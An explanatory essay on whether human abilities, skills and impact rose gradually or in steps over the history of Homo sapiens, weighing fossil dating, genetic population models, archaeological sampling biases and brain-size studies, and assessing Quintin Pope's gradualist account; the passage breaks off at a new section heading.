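# Did human capability rise smoothly or in steps? Genes, culture and the 300,000 years of Homo sapiens

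## The claim and the timescale

*Homo sapiens* is the only surviving hominin species. Hominins are all the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, which happened roughly 6 to 7 million years ago. The oldest fossils that most specialists count as *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, so the species has existed for about the last twentieth of hominin history. Stone tools and the use of fire are far older than the species, but boats, sewn clothing, farming, cities, medicine and mathematics all appeared within that last twentieth, most of them near its end.

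Researchers disagree about why. Some argue that hominin brains improved gradually throughout, and that achievement rose sharply only when people began to build on what earlier generations had learned. Others give genetic change a larger role, and disagree about when it happened.

### The dates

| Event | Years ago | Share of hominin history since then |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 6–7 million | 100% |
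| First stone tools | 3.3 million (claimed), 2.6 million (undisputed) | 51% or 40% |
| Earliest fossils of the genus *Homo* | 2.8 million | 43% |
| Split from the Neanderthal line | 765,000–550,000 | 12–8% |
| Jebel Irhoud fossils, Morocco | about 300,000 | 4.6% |
| Main spread out of Africa | 70,000–50,000 | about 1% |
| Farming | about 11,000 | 0.17% |
| Writing | about 5,200 | 0.08% |

The last column assumes that the human and chimpanzee lineages split 6.5 million years ago. A split 6 million years ago would make the share for *Homo sapiens* 5%, and a split 7 million years ago would make it 4.3%.

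The date for the Neanderthal line comes from ancient DNA. In *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) cite the range in the table for the last common ancestor of living people, Neanderthals and Denisovans (the Neanderthals' Asian sister group). They note that some anatomical arguments put the split before 800,000 years ago. They also describe jaws and teeth from a cave in Casablanca that are about 773,000 years old. These fossils combine primitive traits with others that resemble those of later *Homo sapiens*, which places them near the split. The date for the spread out of Africa comes from *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, a preprint by Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2026) that summarises many genetic studies. This date is for the dispersal from which people outside Africa mainly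 descend. Smaller groups had reached the Near East earlier.

Evolution works by generations, and at 27 years per generation, 300,000 years is about 11,000 generations. Geneticists use slightly different generation lengths. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues use 25 years, which gives 12,000 generations, while Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, use 29, which gives about 10,300. At 27 years, the main spread out of Africa happened 1,900 to 2,600 generations ago, farming began about 400 generations ago and writing fewer than 200. Farming therefore covers less than 4% of the generations of *Homo sapiens*, so the imbalance that makes the species look odd among hominins also appears within its own history.

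### How firm the 300,000-year figure is

Much of the support for the 300,000-year figure comes from one site, Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Miners found it in the 1960s, and specialists have since greatly revised the age and classification of its fossils. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* tabulates the changes. An early description classed the find as an African Neanderthal of about 40,000 years ago. Later workers classed it as an archaic form that foreshadowed modern humans, at 90,000 to 190,000 years, and then as an early *Homo sapiens* of about 160,000. Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017), in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin*, reported further fossils and an age of 315,000 years, plus or minus 34,000. The age comes from thermoluminescence, which measures how much radiation a flint has absorbed since fire last heated it. The stated error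 alone gives a range of 281,000 to 349,000 years.

Other African fossils make the date more secure than this history suggests. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues list skulls with both archaic and modern traits from Eliye Springs in Kenya (about 285,000 years old), Florisbad in South Africa (259,000), Laetoli in Tanzania (250,000) and Omo Kibish in Ethiopia (233,000), with margins of error between 15,000 and 50,000 years. Even if someone redated Jebel Irhoud again, the species would still go back about 250,000 years.

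Whether the Moroccan fossils belong to *Homo sapiens* depends partly on how the species is defined. Their face, jaw and teeth align with those of early or recent modern humans, but the braincase does not. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *The first of our kind* (2017), which announced the find, took this to mean that brain shape continued to evolve within the lineage. A definition that requires a modern braincase gives the species a later start. Jakobsson and colleagues list the fossils from Omo Kibish, around 230,000 years old, and Border Cave in South Africa, 171,000 to 152,000 years old, among the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils with modern features.

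The evidence also does not point to one birthplace. Scerri and colleagues argued in *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* (2018) that the lineage goes back at least 500,000 years, appears in fossils by about 300,000 years ago and consisted of physically varied populations spread over the continent. Robert Foley of Cambridge, who took no part in the Jebel Irhoud work, described the Africa of that time to Nature Middle East (2017) as a mosaic of hominin populations, from which one form came to predominate tens of thousands of years later. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues tested the idea by simulating populations that grew, shrank and moved with the climate, to see which starting point best reproduced the genetic differences among African hunter-gatherers. The results modestly favoured a start across the whole continent, with a probability of 0.52, against 0.26 for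 a southern start, 0.21 for a northern one and 0.01 for an eastern one.

Geneticists who look further back also find deep subdivision, but they disagree about its form. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, compared the two copies of the genome that each person carries. Researchers can estimate how long ago the two copies of each stretch shared an ancestor. How those ages change along the genome depends on whether the ancestral population was once divided or was a single population that varied in size. In people from 26 present-day populations, the best-fitting model had a split about 1.5 million years ago, followed by a merger about 300,000 years ago in which one branch contributed some 80% of the ancestry and the other 20%.

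Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, also found two ancestral branches more than a million years old, but in their models the branches exchanged migrants for hundreds of thousands of years and stayed similar. In the best-fitting version, this exchange ended about 480,000 years ago. The main mergers came about 120,000 to 100,000 years ago, and a smaller one followed in West Africa about 25,000 years ago. The results conflict partly because the models rest on different assumptions. Cousins and colleagues assume complete isolation between split and merger, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule out several mergers or continuous exchange. Ragsdale and colleagues allow exchange but assume that the ancestral branches stayed constant in size. Older DNA could settle the matter directly, but no one has recovered an African genome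 older than about 15,000 years.

The same problem affects estimates of when the oldest division arose among people alive today or in the recent past. Jakobsson and colleagues estimate that the ancestors of ancient southern Africans separated from everyone else 310,000 to 240,000 years ago, while Ragsdale and colleagues estimate 135,000 to 120,000 years ago for a closely related comparison.

So 300,000 years is a fair round number for the age of the first fossils that look substantially like us, but it does not mark the sudden appearance of a new kind of mind. If we count from the Neanderthal split instead, the lineage has had 20,000 to 28,000 generations, about twice as many or more, and occupies 8 to 12% of hominin history.

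### The smooth-improvement account

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), by the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope, is the clearest short statement of the gradual account. Pope argues that human history is a poor guide to how suddenly artificial intelligence will improve, but his three claims about human evolution can be judged independently of that argument.

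1. Individual ability rose smoothly. Ancestral capabilities "increased smoothly as their brains increased in scale and/or algorithmic efficiency".
2. The improvement had little effect on what hominins achieved until culture could carry knowledge from one generation to the next.
3. Once culture did so, accumulated knowledge grew far faster than genes could change, and this produced the abrupt rise.

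Pope's second claim is defensible only if it means that better brains helped individuals to survive without leaving behind a growing stock of skills. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so selection is unlikely to have kept enlarging brains that gave their owners no advantage.

The third claim rests on a contrast between humans and most other animals. In most animals, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when the generation dies, and only a slight shift in gene frequencies remains. Humans pass some of their learning on. To estimate the difference this makes, Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes for a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes part of the shared culture, culture advances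 about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The contrast is too stark, since young chimpanzees learn skills such as nut-cracking from their elders. The argument still holds if the claim is only that very little of what apes learn from each other accumulates. A worse problem is that the calculation compares moments of learning in one brain with generations of selection across a species, and no one knows how many of those moments equal one generation of selection. Even if the ratio is right, it explains only why culture would change faster than genes once culture had begun to accumulate. A hominin of a million years ago also learned in seconds and reproduced over decades, so the ratio would have been enormous then too. Something else has to explain why accumulation began when it did, and Pope does not say when that was.

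He does say that evolution changed the brain's architecture very little while culture took off. That commits him to a cultural explanation of the recent gains.

### The challenge, and the rival accounts

The short history of *Homo sapiens* makes it hard to explain much of what the species has done by gradual brain improvement. If individual ability rose at a constant rate from the chimpanzee split to today, only 4 to 5% of the rise came in the last 300,000 years. Human achievement grew by far more than that in the same period. Smooth improvement alone therefore cannot explain the gains, and they must come from culture, from a genetic step (a jump in ability over a period that is short compared with the earlier trend), or from both.

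Smooth growth need not be constant, and the share of the gain that falls in the last 300,000 years depends on the shape of the curve. For illustration, if ability tripled over 6.5 million years by steady compounding, the last 300,000 years would account for about 7% of the total gain. If all of the improvement came at an even pace within the last 2 million years, the share would be 15%. Both shares are small, though 15% of the whole distance from ape to human is not obviously negligible.

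The weaker premise is that achievement rises roughly in proportion to ability, which may not be true. If skills accumulate only when learners copy them accurately enough, a slight, gradual improvement could carry a population past that threshold, and cultural accumulation could then produce the remaining gains. On this reading, the challenge doesn't refute Pope's account, because it allows culture as one possible explanation, and that is the one he gives. But he still has to explain what started the accumulation. A smooth rise in ability, a genetic change that improved teaching or language, or population growth could each have done so.

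Modern behaviour also appeared well after modern bodies, a gap that archaeologists call the "sapient paradox". In *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* the palaeontologist Nick Longrich describes a view he calls the "Great Leap", in which tools stayed simple for most of the species' existence and complex weapons, needles and representational art began to appear about 65,000 to 50,000 years ago. On that dating, nearly 9,000 of the species' 11,000 generations had passed by then. Jakobsson and colleagues put some of the earliest evidence of modern behaviour at 100,000 years ago or more, which shortens the gap but does not close it.

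Four accounts compete with Pope's or modify it:

- A late genetic step: a change in the brain some 65,000 to 50,000 years ago completed the modern mind, and the richer tools and art followed from it.
- A step at the species' origin: ability jumped about 300,000 years ago, and culture took most of the time since then to make use of it.
- Continued genetic improvement: selection went on raising ability after the species appeared, so that its first members could not have learned everything that people learn now.
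- No step at all: ability and the stock of skills both grew gradually, and the apparent jumps come from gaps in the archaeological record.

Longrich rejects the late step on the grounds of shared ancestry. All living peoples sing, teach, trade, wear ornaments and keep moral rules. He dates their common ancestors to between 350,000 and 260,000 years ago, and thinks everyone more likely inherited the capacity for these things from those ancestors than evolved it separately in each population after 65,000 years ago. He doesn't consider that a useful gene could have arisen once, late, and spread by migration between populations that had already separated. The more isolated those populations were, the less likely this is. Ragsdale and colleagues infer low to moderate gene flow between the ancestors of the Nama of southern Africa and other Africans after their split. Jakobsson and colleagues, working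 from ancient skeletons, detect no gene flow into southernmost Africa until about 1,300 years ago, although they think people probably carried genes out of it, perhaps as early as 70,000 years ago. If Jakobsson and colleagues are right, a late mutation shared by every living population would have had to begin in the south and spread north.

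## What "capability", "smooth" and "step" mean

### Three kinds of capability

Much of the disagreement over Pope's account comes from the word "capability", which covers three different things:

- Individual ability is what one brain could learn or work out, given a fixed upbringing.
- A population's repertoire is the stock of skills, tools and knowledge that its members hold and pass on.
- Impact is a population's effect on the world: how many people there are, how much of the planet they occupy, and what happens to other species around them.

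One of these can change quickly while another changes slowly. Only six or seven generations separate a child born in 1850 from one born in 2026, so the two differ very little in inherited ability. But the later child will be able to cross an ocean in a day and cure an infection with a pill, because the repertoire has grown so much. Better food and schooling also change how a brain develops, which is why the definition of individual ability holds upbringing fixed. An epidemic that killed the only boatbuilders on an island would shrink the repertoire without changing the survivors' ability. Impact can also rise quickly on its own, as when people reach an empty continent with the tools they already have and multiply there.

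Pope claims only that individual ability rose smoothly, so sudden growth in tools or population cannot refute him without an argument that connects that growth to the brain. In *Artifacts, Symbols, Thoughts*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny describes how archaeologists used to assume that changes in hominin objects tracked advances in hominin thinking fairly directly. On that view, the "Upper Paleolithic Transition", an apparently abrupt rise in the complexity and variety of objects, marked the arrival of the fully human mind. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* cites many researchers who still treat the spread of sophisticated objects 70,000 to 50,000 years ago as a sign of full language, abstract thought, long-range planning or better working memory. The objects are evidence of a larger repertoire, but whether people's brains had also changed is a separate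 question.

The distinction also affects the "sapient paradox", the delay between modern bodies and modern behaviour. A reader commenting on Sarah Constantin's blog points out that modern anatomy is the end of a long trend in brain size, while modern behaviour is the start of a trend in what people did. Even if new finds closed the gap between the two dates, it would still be unclear why so little new behaviour accumulated over the millions of years when brains were growing.

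### Steps, rate changes and steady acceleration

A step is a jump in a quantity within a time that is short compared with the trend before it. A rate change is a lasting change in how fast the quantity grows, without a jump in its level. Suppose a population has 1,000 skills and gains 10 more every thousand years. A gain of 500 within a century or two, followed by a return to the old pace, would be a step. A lasting rise in the pace to 50 per thousand years would be a rate change.

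Growth can also accelerate continuously with neither. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals: N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d), where N₀ is the starting amount and d is the doubling time. Each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier ones combined, so most of the growth is always recent, even though nothing special happened at any date. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential but can still have no breaks.

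How growth looks on a chart depends on the scale. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal additions, so an exponential curve looks flat and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the same curve is a straight line. A step from 10 skills to 20 is invisible on a linear chart that runs to 10,000, but on a logarithmic chart it is as tall as a rise from 5,000 to 10,000.

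Individual ability has no natural unit, unlike people and skills, which can in principle be counted. A researcher who scored ability on some test could square all the scores, or take their logarithms, without changing the ranking of any two individuals, and this alone could turn steady growth into accelerating or slowing growth. A real break in the curve would still be there after the change of scale, but its size relative to the rest of the curve would be different. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether ability ever jumped than whether it grew at a constant rate. The share of the gain in ability that falls in the last 300,000 years also depends on the scale.

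The length of time over which researchers measure a change also matters. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The artefact rates came mostly from North America and included changes in the length of stone points, the depth of pit houses and the thickness of pots. Each rate is ln(x₂/x₁)/Δt, the change in the natural logarithm of a size divided by the time taken in millions of years.

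Measured rates of change were slower over longer intervals, for both bodies and artefacts. For artefacts, the best-fit line gives a rate about a quarter as high when the interval is ten times as long. One reason is that changes often reverse. If spearheads lengthen for 300 years and then shorten by the same amount over the next 300, an archaeologist who has only the first and last spearheads will find no change.

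Older finds are usually further apart in time, so change among early people looks slower than it was. Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of why culture seems to change faster towards the present. It is unknown how much of the acceleration over 3 million years this explains. The sample includes no handaxes or other early hominin tools, and the size of a spearhead is a poor guide to how many skills its maker had.

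In the same data, the gap between cultural and biological change grows with the length of time measured. Over a month, artefacts and animal bodies typically change by the same amount, about 1%. Over a year, artefacts change 1.5 times as fast, and over a thousand years nearly 6 times as fast. In ASU News' *Archaeologist wants to hear the whole song of humans' past* (2019), an interview about his later work, Perreault put the overall difference at about 50 times. Pope's ratios are far larger, but he counts moments of learning, while Perreault compares the sizes of objects and bodies. Only Perreault's figure is based on observed change.

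### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a lineage had 10 skills 3 million years ago and doubled that number every 300,000 years. After ten doublings, it would have 10,240 skills today. On a linear chart, the curve stays near the bottom for the first 2 million years, reaching only about 1,000 skills. About 90% of the growth comes in the last million years, and half comes in the last 300,000. On this chart, the recent growth looks like a sudden explosion that needs its own cause, even though the doubling rate never changed.

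A chart of only the last 300,000 years shows a rise from 5,120 skills to 10,240 that never departs from a straight line by more than about 6%. This chart shows no explosion, although the growth follows the same rule as before.

Two other histories have the same number of skills as this one both 300,000 years ago and today. In both, the repertoire at first grows at a rate that would double it every 600,000 years. In the first, the growth rate rises sevenfold 50,000 years ago. In the second, the repertoire jumps by 41% within a thousand years at that date, then grows at its old rate.

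| Years ago | Steady exponential | Rate change | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| 70,000 | 8,710 | 6,680 | 6,680 |
| Just before 50,000 | 9,120 | 6,830 | 6,830 |
| Just after 50,000 | 9,120 | 6,830 | 9,670 |
| 30,000 | 9,550 | 8,030 | 9,890 |
| Today | 10,240 | 10,240 | 10,240 |

Suppose archaeologists can date each site only to within 20,000 years. A site that is really 50,000 years old could then be dated to anywhere from 70,000 to 30,000 years ago. If capability jumped 50,000 years ago, over a thousand years, sites from before and after the jump would be mixed throughout that range, and the jump would look like a slope about 40,000 years long. It would be very hard to distinguish from a real rise that took 10,000 or 20,000 years. Forty thousand years is about 1,500 generations, enough for either natural selection or culture to have produced such a rise. Dates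 for sites about 50,000 years old are usually much more precise, but errors of 20,000 years are common for the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils, so they would blur a step near the species' origin in the same way.

The steady history is the easiest of the three to recognise. Just before 50,000 years ago it has a third more skills than the others, a difference archaeologists would notice if they could estimate a repertoire to within 10%. To tell the step from the rate change, they would need good evidence from about 30,000 years ago, when the two differ by 23%. In practice, nobody can estimate an ancient repertoire to within 10%. On a logarithmic chart of the full 3 million years, the three histories would almost coincide, because the chart would cover ten doublings and the histories never differ by as much as half a doubling.

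Independent dates from many sites would place the middle of the change much more precisely than any single date. To work out how long the change took, researchers would also need to know how the dating errors are distributed and be sure that the dates share no error. Undisturbed layers in a single cave also help, because they lie in order of age even where their measured dates overlap.

### How a patchy record makes false steps

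Perreault discusses these problems at length in his 2019 book, *The Quality of the Archaeological Record*. In a review of the same title, Fuks (2021) lists the four properties of archaeological data that Perreault thinks limit what anyone can learn from them: how much time and space the data cover, how far apart the observations lie, how much time each observation lumps together, and how many aspects of the past the data preserve.

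Perreault collected dates from 402 journal articles to measure how far apart observations lie. The expected gap between one dated unit (a layer, a site or a period) and the next grows almost in proportion to age. It is about 770 years for material 10,000 years old, 3,800 years for material 60,000 years old and 8,500 years for material 150,000 years old. Beyond 2.4 million years ago, the gaps are hundreds of thousands of years long. Observations from early human history are therefore widely spaced, and whatever happened between two of them looks like a single change. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* makes a similar point that an apparently sudden novelty may result from many small modifications that are invisible at the scale of study.

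Fuks objects that laboratory methods keep extending these limits. Geneticists have used ancient DNA to reconstruct family ties among people in prehistoric graves, the kind of detail Perreault thought out of reach. The objection has less force so far for early *Homo sapiens*, because no one has recovered African genomes anywhere near that old.

Decay also produces false steps. Stone lasts, while wood, hide and plant fibre usually rot, so people with elaborate wooden and woven equipment can leave behind little more than stone flakes. The study that cites many authors on the period 70,000 to 50,000 years ago tested this on three contemporary African forager groups. All three are fully modern in their behaviour, yet their sets of objects are typically small, and few of the objects had parts likely to last once the researchers excluded traded materials. An archaeologist in the distant future would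 find little evidence that these people used symbols. An apparent burst of symbolic behaviour could therefore come from a switch to durable materials, or from people moving camp less often.

The oldest known example of a practice is also almost always younger than the practice itself. If people did something for the last T years and archaeologists have n examples scattered at random over that time, the oldest will on average date from T/(n + 1) years after the practice began. For a practice 200,000 years old, the expected gap is 20,000 years with nine finds and 50,000 years with three. The gap is larger still if early examples are less likely to survive. Practices that began at different times will seem to have appeared together if their first known examples all come from the earliest period that archaeologists have sampled well.

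Uneven digging makes this worse. Archaeologists have worked so intensively in Europe that one study found its Upper Palaeolithic (later Old Stone Age) sites close to exhaustion, according to ASU News. Africa, where the species arose, has far fewer excavated sites for its size. A skill that developed slowly in Africa and reached Europe with migrants would look like a sudden invention in the European record. Even Ethiopia's Afar region, one of the richest sources of hominin fossils, is poorly sampled for the time between 3 and 2.5 million years ago, according to an abstract by Alemseged and colleagues for the Paleoanthropology Society (2019). The earliest fossils of *Homo* and the first undisputed stone tools both date from that time.

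*Game-Changing Innovations* also warns that gradual change can leave so few traces that it looks sudden. Its model produces gradual or abrupt growth depending on the settings, and it is one of several models in which a small change in how people learn or invent can set off a surge. So even a real step in the repertoire would not be enough to show that the brain had changed.

At least one apparent step remains on closer inspection. *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago* (Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, 2024) corrected the Old World record for the loss of older objects and still found a rapid increase. This weakens the suggestion, made by some archaeologists, that symbolic objects increased gradually and the rise looks rapid only because older ones have been lost. But correcting for decay does not by itself correct for uneven digging, and a larger population would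 make more beads and carvings even if each person was no more skilled.

### How long deposits make false smoothness

Mixing can cause the opposite error, making a fast change look gradual. Suppose hunters replaced one kind of spear point with another within a century, but the layer containing both took 5,000 years to build up. Archaeologists who treat the layer as one unit will find the two kinds together and may infer a long, gradual changeover. Burrowing animals, trampling and erosion can also mix older and younger layers. In Perreault's survey, the typical unit with more than one date covered 400 years, and the expected span for material more than about 9,400 years old was over a thousand years. Grouping finds into named periods, each thousands of years long, has the same effect.

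The two errors can affect the same site. Mixing hides abrupt changes within a layer, while a long gap before the next layer makes gradual change look abrupt.

### Evidence for and against smoothness

In *Guest Editorial*, an essay in the journal Antiquity, Perreault (2023) argues that archaeologists too often accept an explanation because it fits the data, even when rival explanations fit equally well. He wants evidence that can distinguish between them. A rise in ornaments 45,000 years ago could reflect a change in the brain, a larger population or a better-preserved record, so it does little to decide among the three.

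The best evidence that individual ability rose smoothly would be a dense series of well-dated fossils in which braincases change without any jump larger than the ordinary variation between individuals, together with genetic changes affecting the brain that are spread widely over time. A cluster of such genetic changes within a short period would count against a smooth rise, especially if all living people shared them, Neanderthals lacked them, and researchers could show that they affect learning or language. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, because skulls show only size and shape and researchers cannot test the abilities of extinct hominins.

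New excavations would support a smooth rise in the repertoire if they kept pushing back the first dates of skills by different amounts, so that skills that once seemed to appear together turned out to have appeared at different times. Finding intermediate forms in the gaps would also support it. The evidence for a step would be strong if many unrelated skills appeared close together in continuous, well-dated sequences in several regions, and if the jump remained after correcting for decay and uneven excavation.

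Impact is smooth if populations grew and spread at the pace that earlier trends predict. Evidence against smoothness would include a sudden jump in population, a rapid spread into habitats that earlier hominins had never occupied, or a wave of extinctions soon after people arrived. None of these would be enough to identify the cause. For example, a change in climate can open a route across a desert to people whose tools and brains have not changed.

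## Brain size and brain shape in the fossil record

Pope's first claim is that individual ability rose smoothly as brains improved. Brains do not fossilise, so the evidence comes from braincases. Researchers use scans, casts or sediment that hardened inside a fossil skull to measure its endocranial volume, the space inside it, which closely tracks brain size. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) gives an average of 454 cm³ for the earliest hominins and the side branches that lived alongside *Homo*, only slightly more than for living great apes. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) gives about 500 to 750 cm³ for the first species of *Homo*, 900 to 1,150 for most *Homo erectus* and about 1,350 for *Homo sapiens*.

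Brain size also varies a good deal among healthy adults. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) estimates the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, at about 10% of brain size. The line he fitted through the logarithms of 233 fossil brain volumes rises by 13 of these standard deviations over 3.2 million years, which is about 52% per million years, or 0.001% per generation.

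Researchers agree that brain size increased overall, but they disagree about whether brains grew within species or new species appeared with larger brains, and whether the growth was steady or came in bursts.

### Growth within species

The largest analysis, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), covers 285 skulls from about 7 million years and 431 estimates of body mass. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so the team asked whether brains had grown relative to bodies.

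To separate growth within species from differences between them, they split each skull's age into two numbers: the average age of its species, and the skull's distance from that average. A skull 1.2 million years old, from a species averaging 1 million, would get the values 1 million and 200,000. They split body mass in the same way and fitted all four numbers at once:

log(volume) = a + b₁(species' average mass) + b₂(distance from that mass) + b₃(species' average age) + b₄(distance from that age) + ancestry

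The ancestry term accounts for the resemblance between closely related species. In the main version of the model, b₄ can also differ between species.

Within a species, later skulls held larger brains than earlier ones. Species with heavier bodies also had larger brains, but body mass did not predict brain size within a species. After accounting for these effects, species that lived later showed no further increase. Puschel and colleagues infer that brains grew along each lineage, and that new species kept these gains because their bodies were larger too. The number of branching points between the root of the family tree and each species did not predict brain size, which is evidence against the idea that brains enlarged mainly when species split.

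Many of the fossils have uncertain dates or disputed species names, so the team ran each model 1,000 times. Each run used a different family tree, with dates, masses and disputed names drawn at random from the plausible options. The team accepted an effect only if it was statistically significant in at least 95% of the runs. The result also held when they merged similar species or left out doubtful fossils.

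Body mass is the weakest part of the data. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no estimate, so the team drew one at random from the range for the species, taking account of period and region where the sample was large enough. A random value can't show whether a particular large-brained individual also had a large body. If bodies also got larger over time within a species, some of the growth in relative brain size could be growth of the whole body. The problem is less serious because a different way of filling the gaps gave the same results, and because the link between brain and body size within a species is weak in large samples of living primates.

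Growth was also faster in later species. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' growth rate and how recently it lived is 0.74, out of a maximum of 1. But a model that gives each species its own rate fits better than one in which the rate rises with time, so the tendency to accelerate has exceptions. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) also reports acceleration. Its best model, which includes both acceleration and a trend towards larger brains, fits clearly better than one with the trend alone (a score of −23.4 against −17.6, where lower is better), but only slightly better than one with acceleration alone (−21.9).

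In the University of Oxford's *Study shows brains grew faster as humans evolved*, Chris Venditti, who worked on the 2024 analysis, compares the increase in brain size within each species to steady software updates rather than the jump from one computer model to the next. The analysis doesn't show that the increase was steady. It fits a single slope to each species, so a short burst followed by a long pause would look the same as continuous growth.

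Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*. They used absolute brain volumes because estimates of body mass add error. Their 94 fossils (the count is from Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*) date from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago.

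The average brain size of a group of lineages can rise because surviving lineages evolve larger brains, a large-brained lineage appears or a small-brained one dies out. Suppose two equally common lineages average 400 and 600 cm³. If the smaller-brained one dies out and the other grows to 650, the average rises from 500 to 650. Growth within the surviving lineage accounts for 50 of the 150 cm³ and extinction for the other 100. Du and colleagues divided the real increase in this way, using periods of 300,000 years. Growth within lineages accounted for most of the real increase, 88% when they recognised few lineages and 64% when they recognised more. The figure depends on how anatomists name fossils, because growth within a lineage is counted as replacement if its early and late members are called two species.

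For hominins as a whole, a gradual increase in brain size fitted the data far better than five alternatives, including random wandering and a long stable period followed by growth. Du and colleagues also calculated how far brains would have grown if selection of typical strength had acted without a pause. Growth over t generations multiplies brain size by (1 + eβ)ᵗ, where e measures how readily a trait responds to selection and β is the strength of selection. With e = 0.00006, β = 0.28 and 11,110 generations, brains grow by about 20% in 300,000 years. Actual growth within lineages fell short of this in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of no change or random drift, so the gradual trend would be an average over changes that the fossils are too far apart in time to show.

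### Studies that find pulses

Gingerich built his set of 233 fossils by combining fourteen earlier studies. After grouping the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years, he found four phases:

- little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago;
- growth from 2 to 1.5 million;
- little change from 1.5 million to 700,000;
- growth from 700,000 to about 10,000 years ago.

The periods of stability and growth overlap. Some stretches that count as stable in the second pause last until 400,000 years ago, while some that count as growth begin 1.1 million years ago. Diniz Filho (2019) cites earlier work that also found a pause, in relative brain size, between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago.

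*Hominin cognitive evolution* (Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar, 2012), one of the fourteen studies, describes abrupt increases in brain size about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, with gradual growth within *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) calls the rise "extremely episodic and irregular".

Weber based his "quantum leaps" on 193 skulls. He fitted straight lines that join at breakpoints and estimated the dates of those breakpoints from the data. The estimates were 2.1 million years ago, with a standard error of 147,000 years, and 113,000 years ago, with a standard error of 64,000. The more recent date is very imprecise, since two standard errors either side of it cover everything from about 240,000 years ago to the present.

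Weber also compared three broad groups, with average brain volumes of 454 cm³ for 28 skulls from before *Homo* or from side branches, 1,012 cm³ for 76 skulls of early and middle *Homo*, and 1,443 cm³ for 89 skulls of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Gradual growth would also produce these large differences, because each group covers a long time. Weber's fitted lines meet at each breakpoint, so they can show a change in the rate of growth but not a step in size. He cautions that what counts as a leap depends on how finely researchers can resolve time.

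### Why the methods disagree

| Study | Fossil skulls | Measure of brain size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puschel and colleagues | 285 | Relative to body mass | Growth within species, faster in later ones |
| Du and colleagues | 94 | Absolute, logarithmic | Gradual overall, 64% or 88% within lineages |
| Gingerich | 233 | Absolute, logarithmic | Two phases of growth and two of little change |
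| Weber | 193 | Absolute, linear | Rate changes 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago |

Much of the disagreement comes from the length of the intervals. Gingerich repeated his analysis on the same skulls, grouping them into intervals of different lengths. Without any grouping, brain size mostly looks stable, with a lot of variation back and forth. Intervals of 50,000 years show stability alternating with random change, 100,000 years show stability alternating with growth, and 200,000 years show random change alternating with growth. A single line fitted to all the skulls shows only growth. He prefers intervals of 100,000 years because the fossil dates are typically accurate to about that.

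Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, explain how one history can produce all these patterns. If selection favours larger brains only weakly, the increase in brain size often reverses, so the same fossils look like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones.

Weber also used plain volumes, which curve upwards even when they grow at a constant percentage rate. This can't fully explain his earlier breakpoint, because Gingerich used logarithms and also found growth beginning about 2 million years ago. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) puts the upturn in relative brain size somewhat earlier, with the appearance of *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago. A rate change early in the history of *Homo* is therefore fairly well supported.

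The answer also depends on which fossils a study includes. Gingerich left out *Paranthropus*, a small-brained side branch with huge teeth, but the other studies included it. *Paranthropus* lowered the average brain size of hominins while it survived, so its extinction raised that average without any lineage evolving a larger brain.

None of this establishes a step in brain size. Even if brains had doubled over the roughly 20,000 generations of Gingerich's first phase of growth, the average increase would have been only 0.0035% per generation. The best candidate for a jump is a skull from Bodo in Ethiopia, about 600,000 years old. *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* (2023) gives its volume as about 1,250 cm³, compared with an average of 883 and a maximum of 1,070 for *Homo erectus* in the last million years. One skull can't give the average for a population,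 but eight skulls from about 430,000 years ago average 1,275 cm³, so the increase was real. There are too few fossils from the intervening period to show whether it took 10,000 years or 300,000.

### Selection or chance

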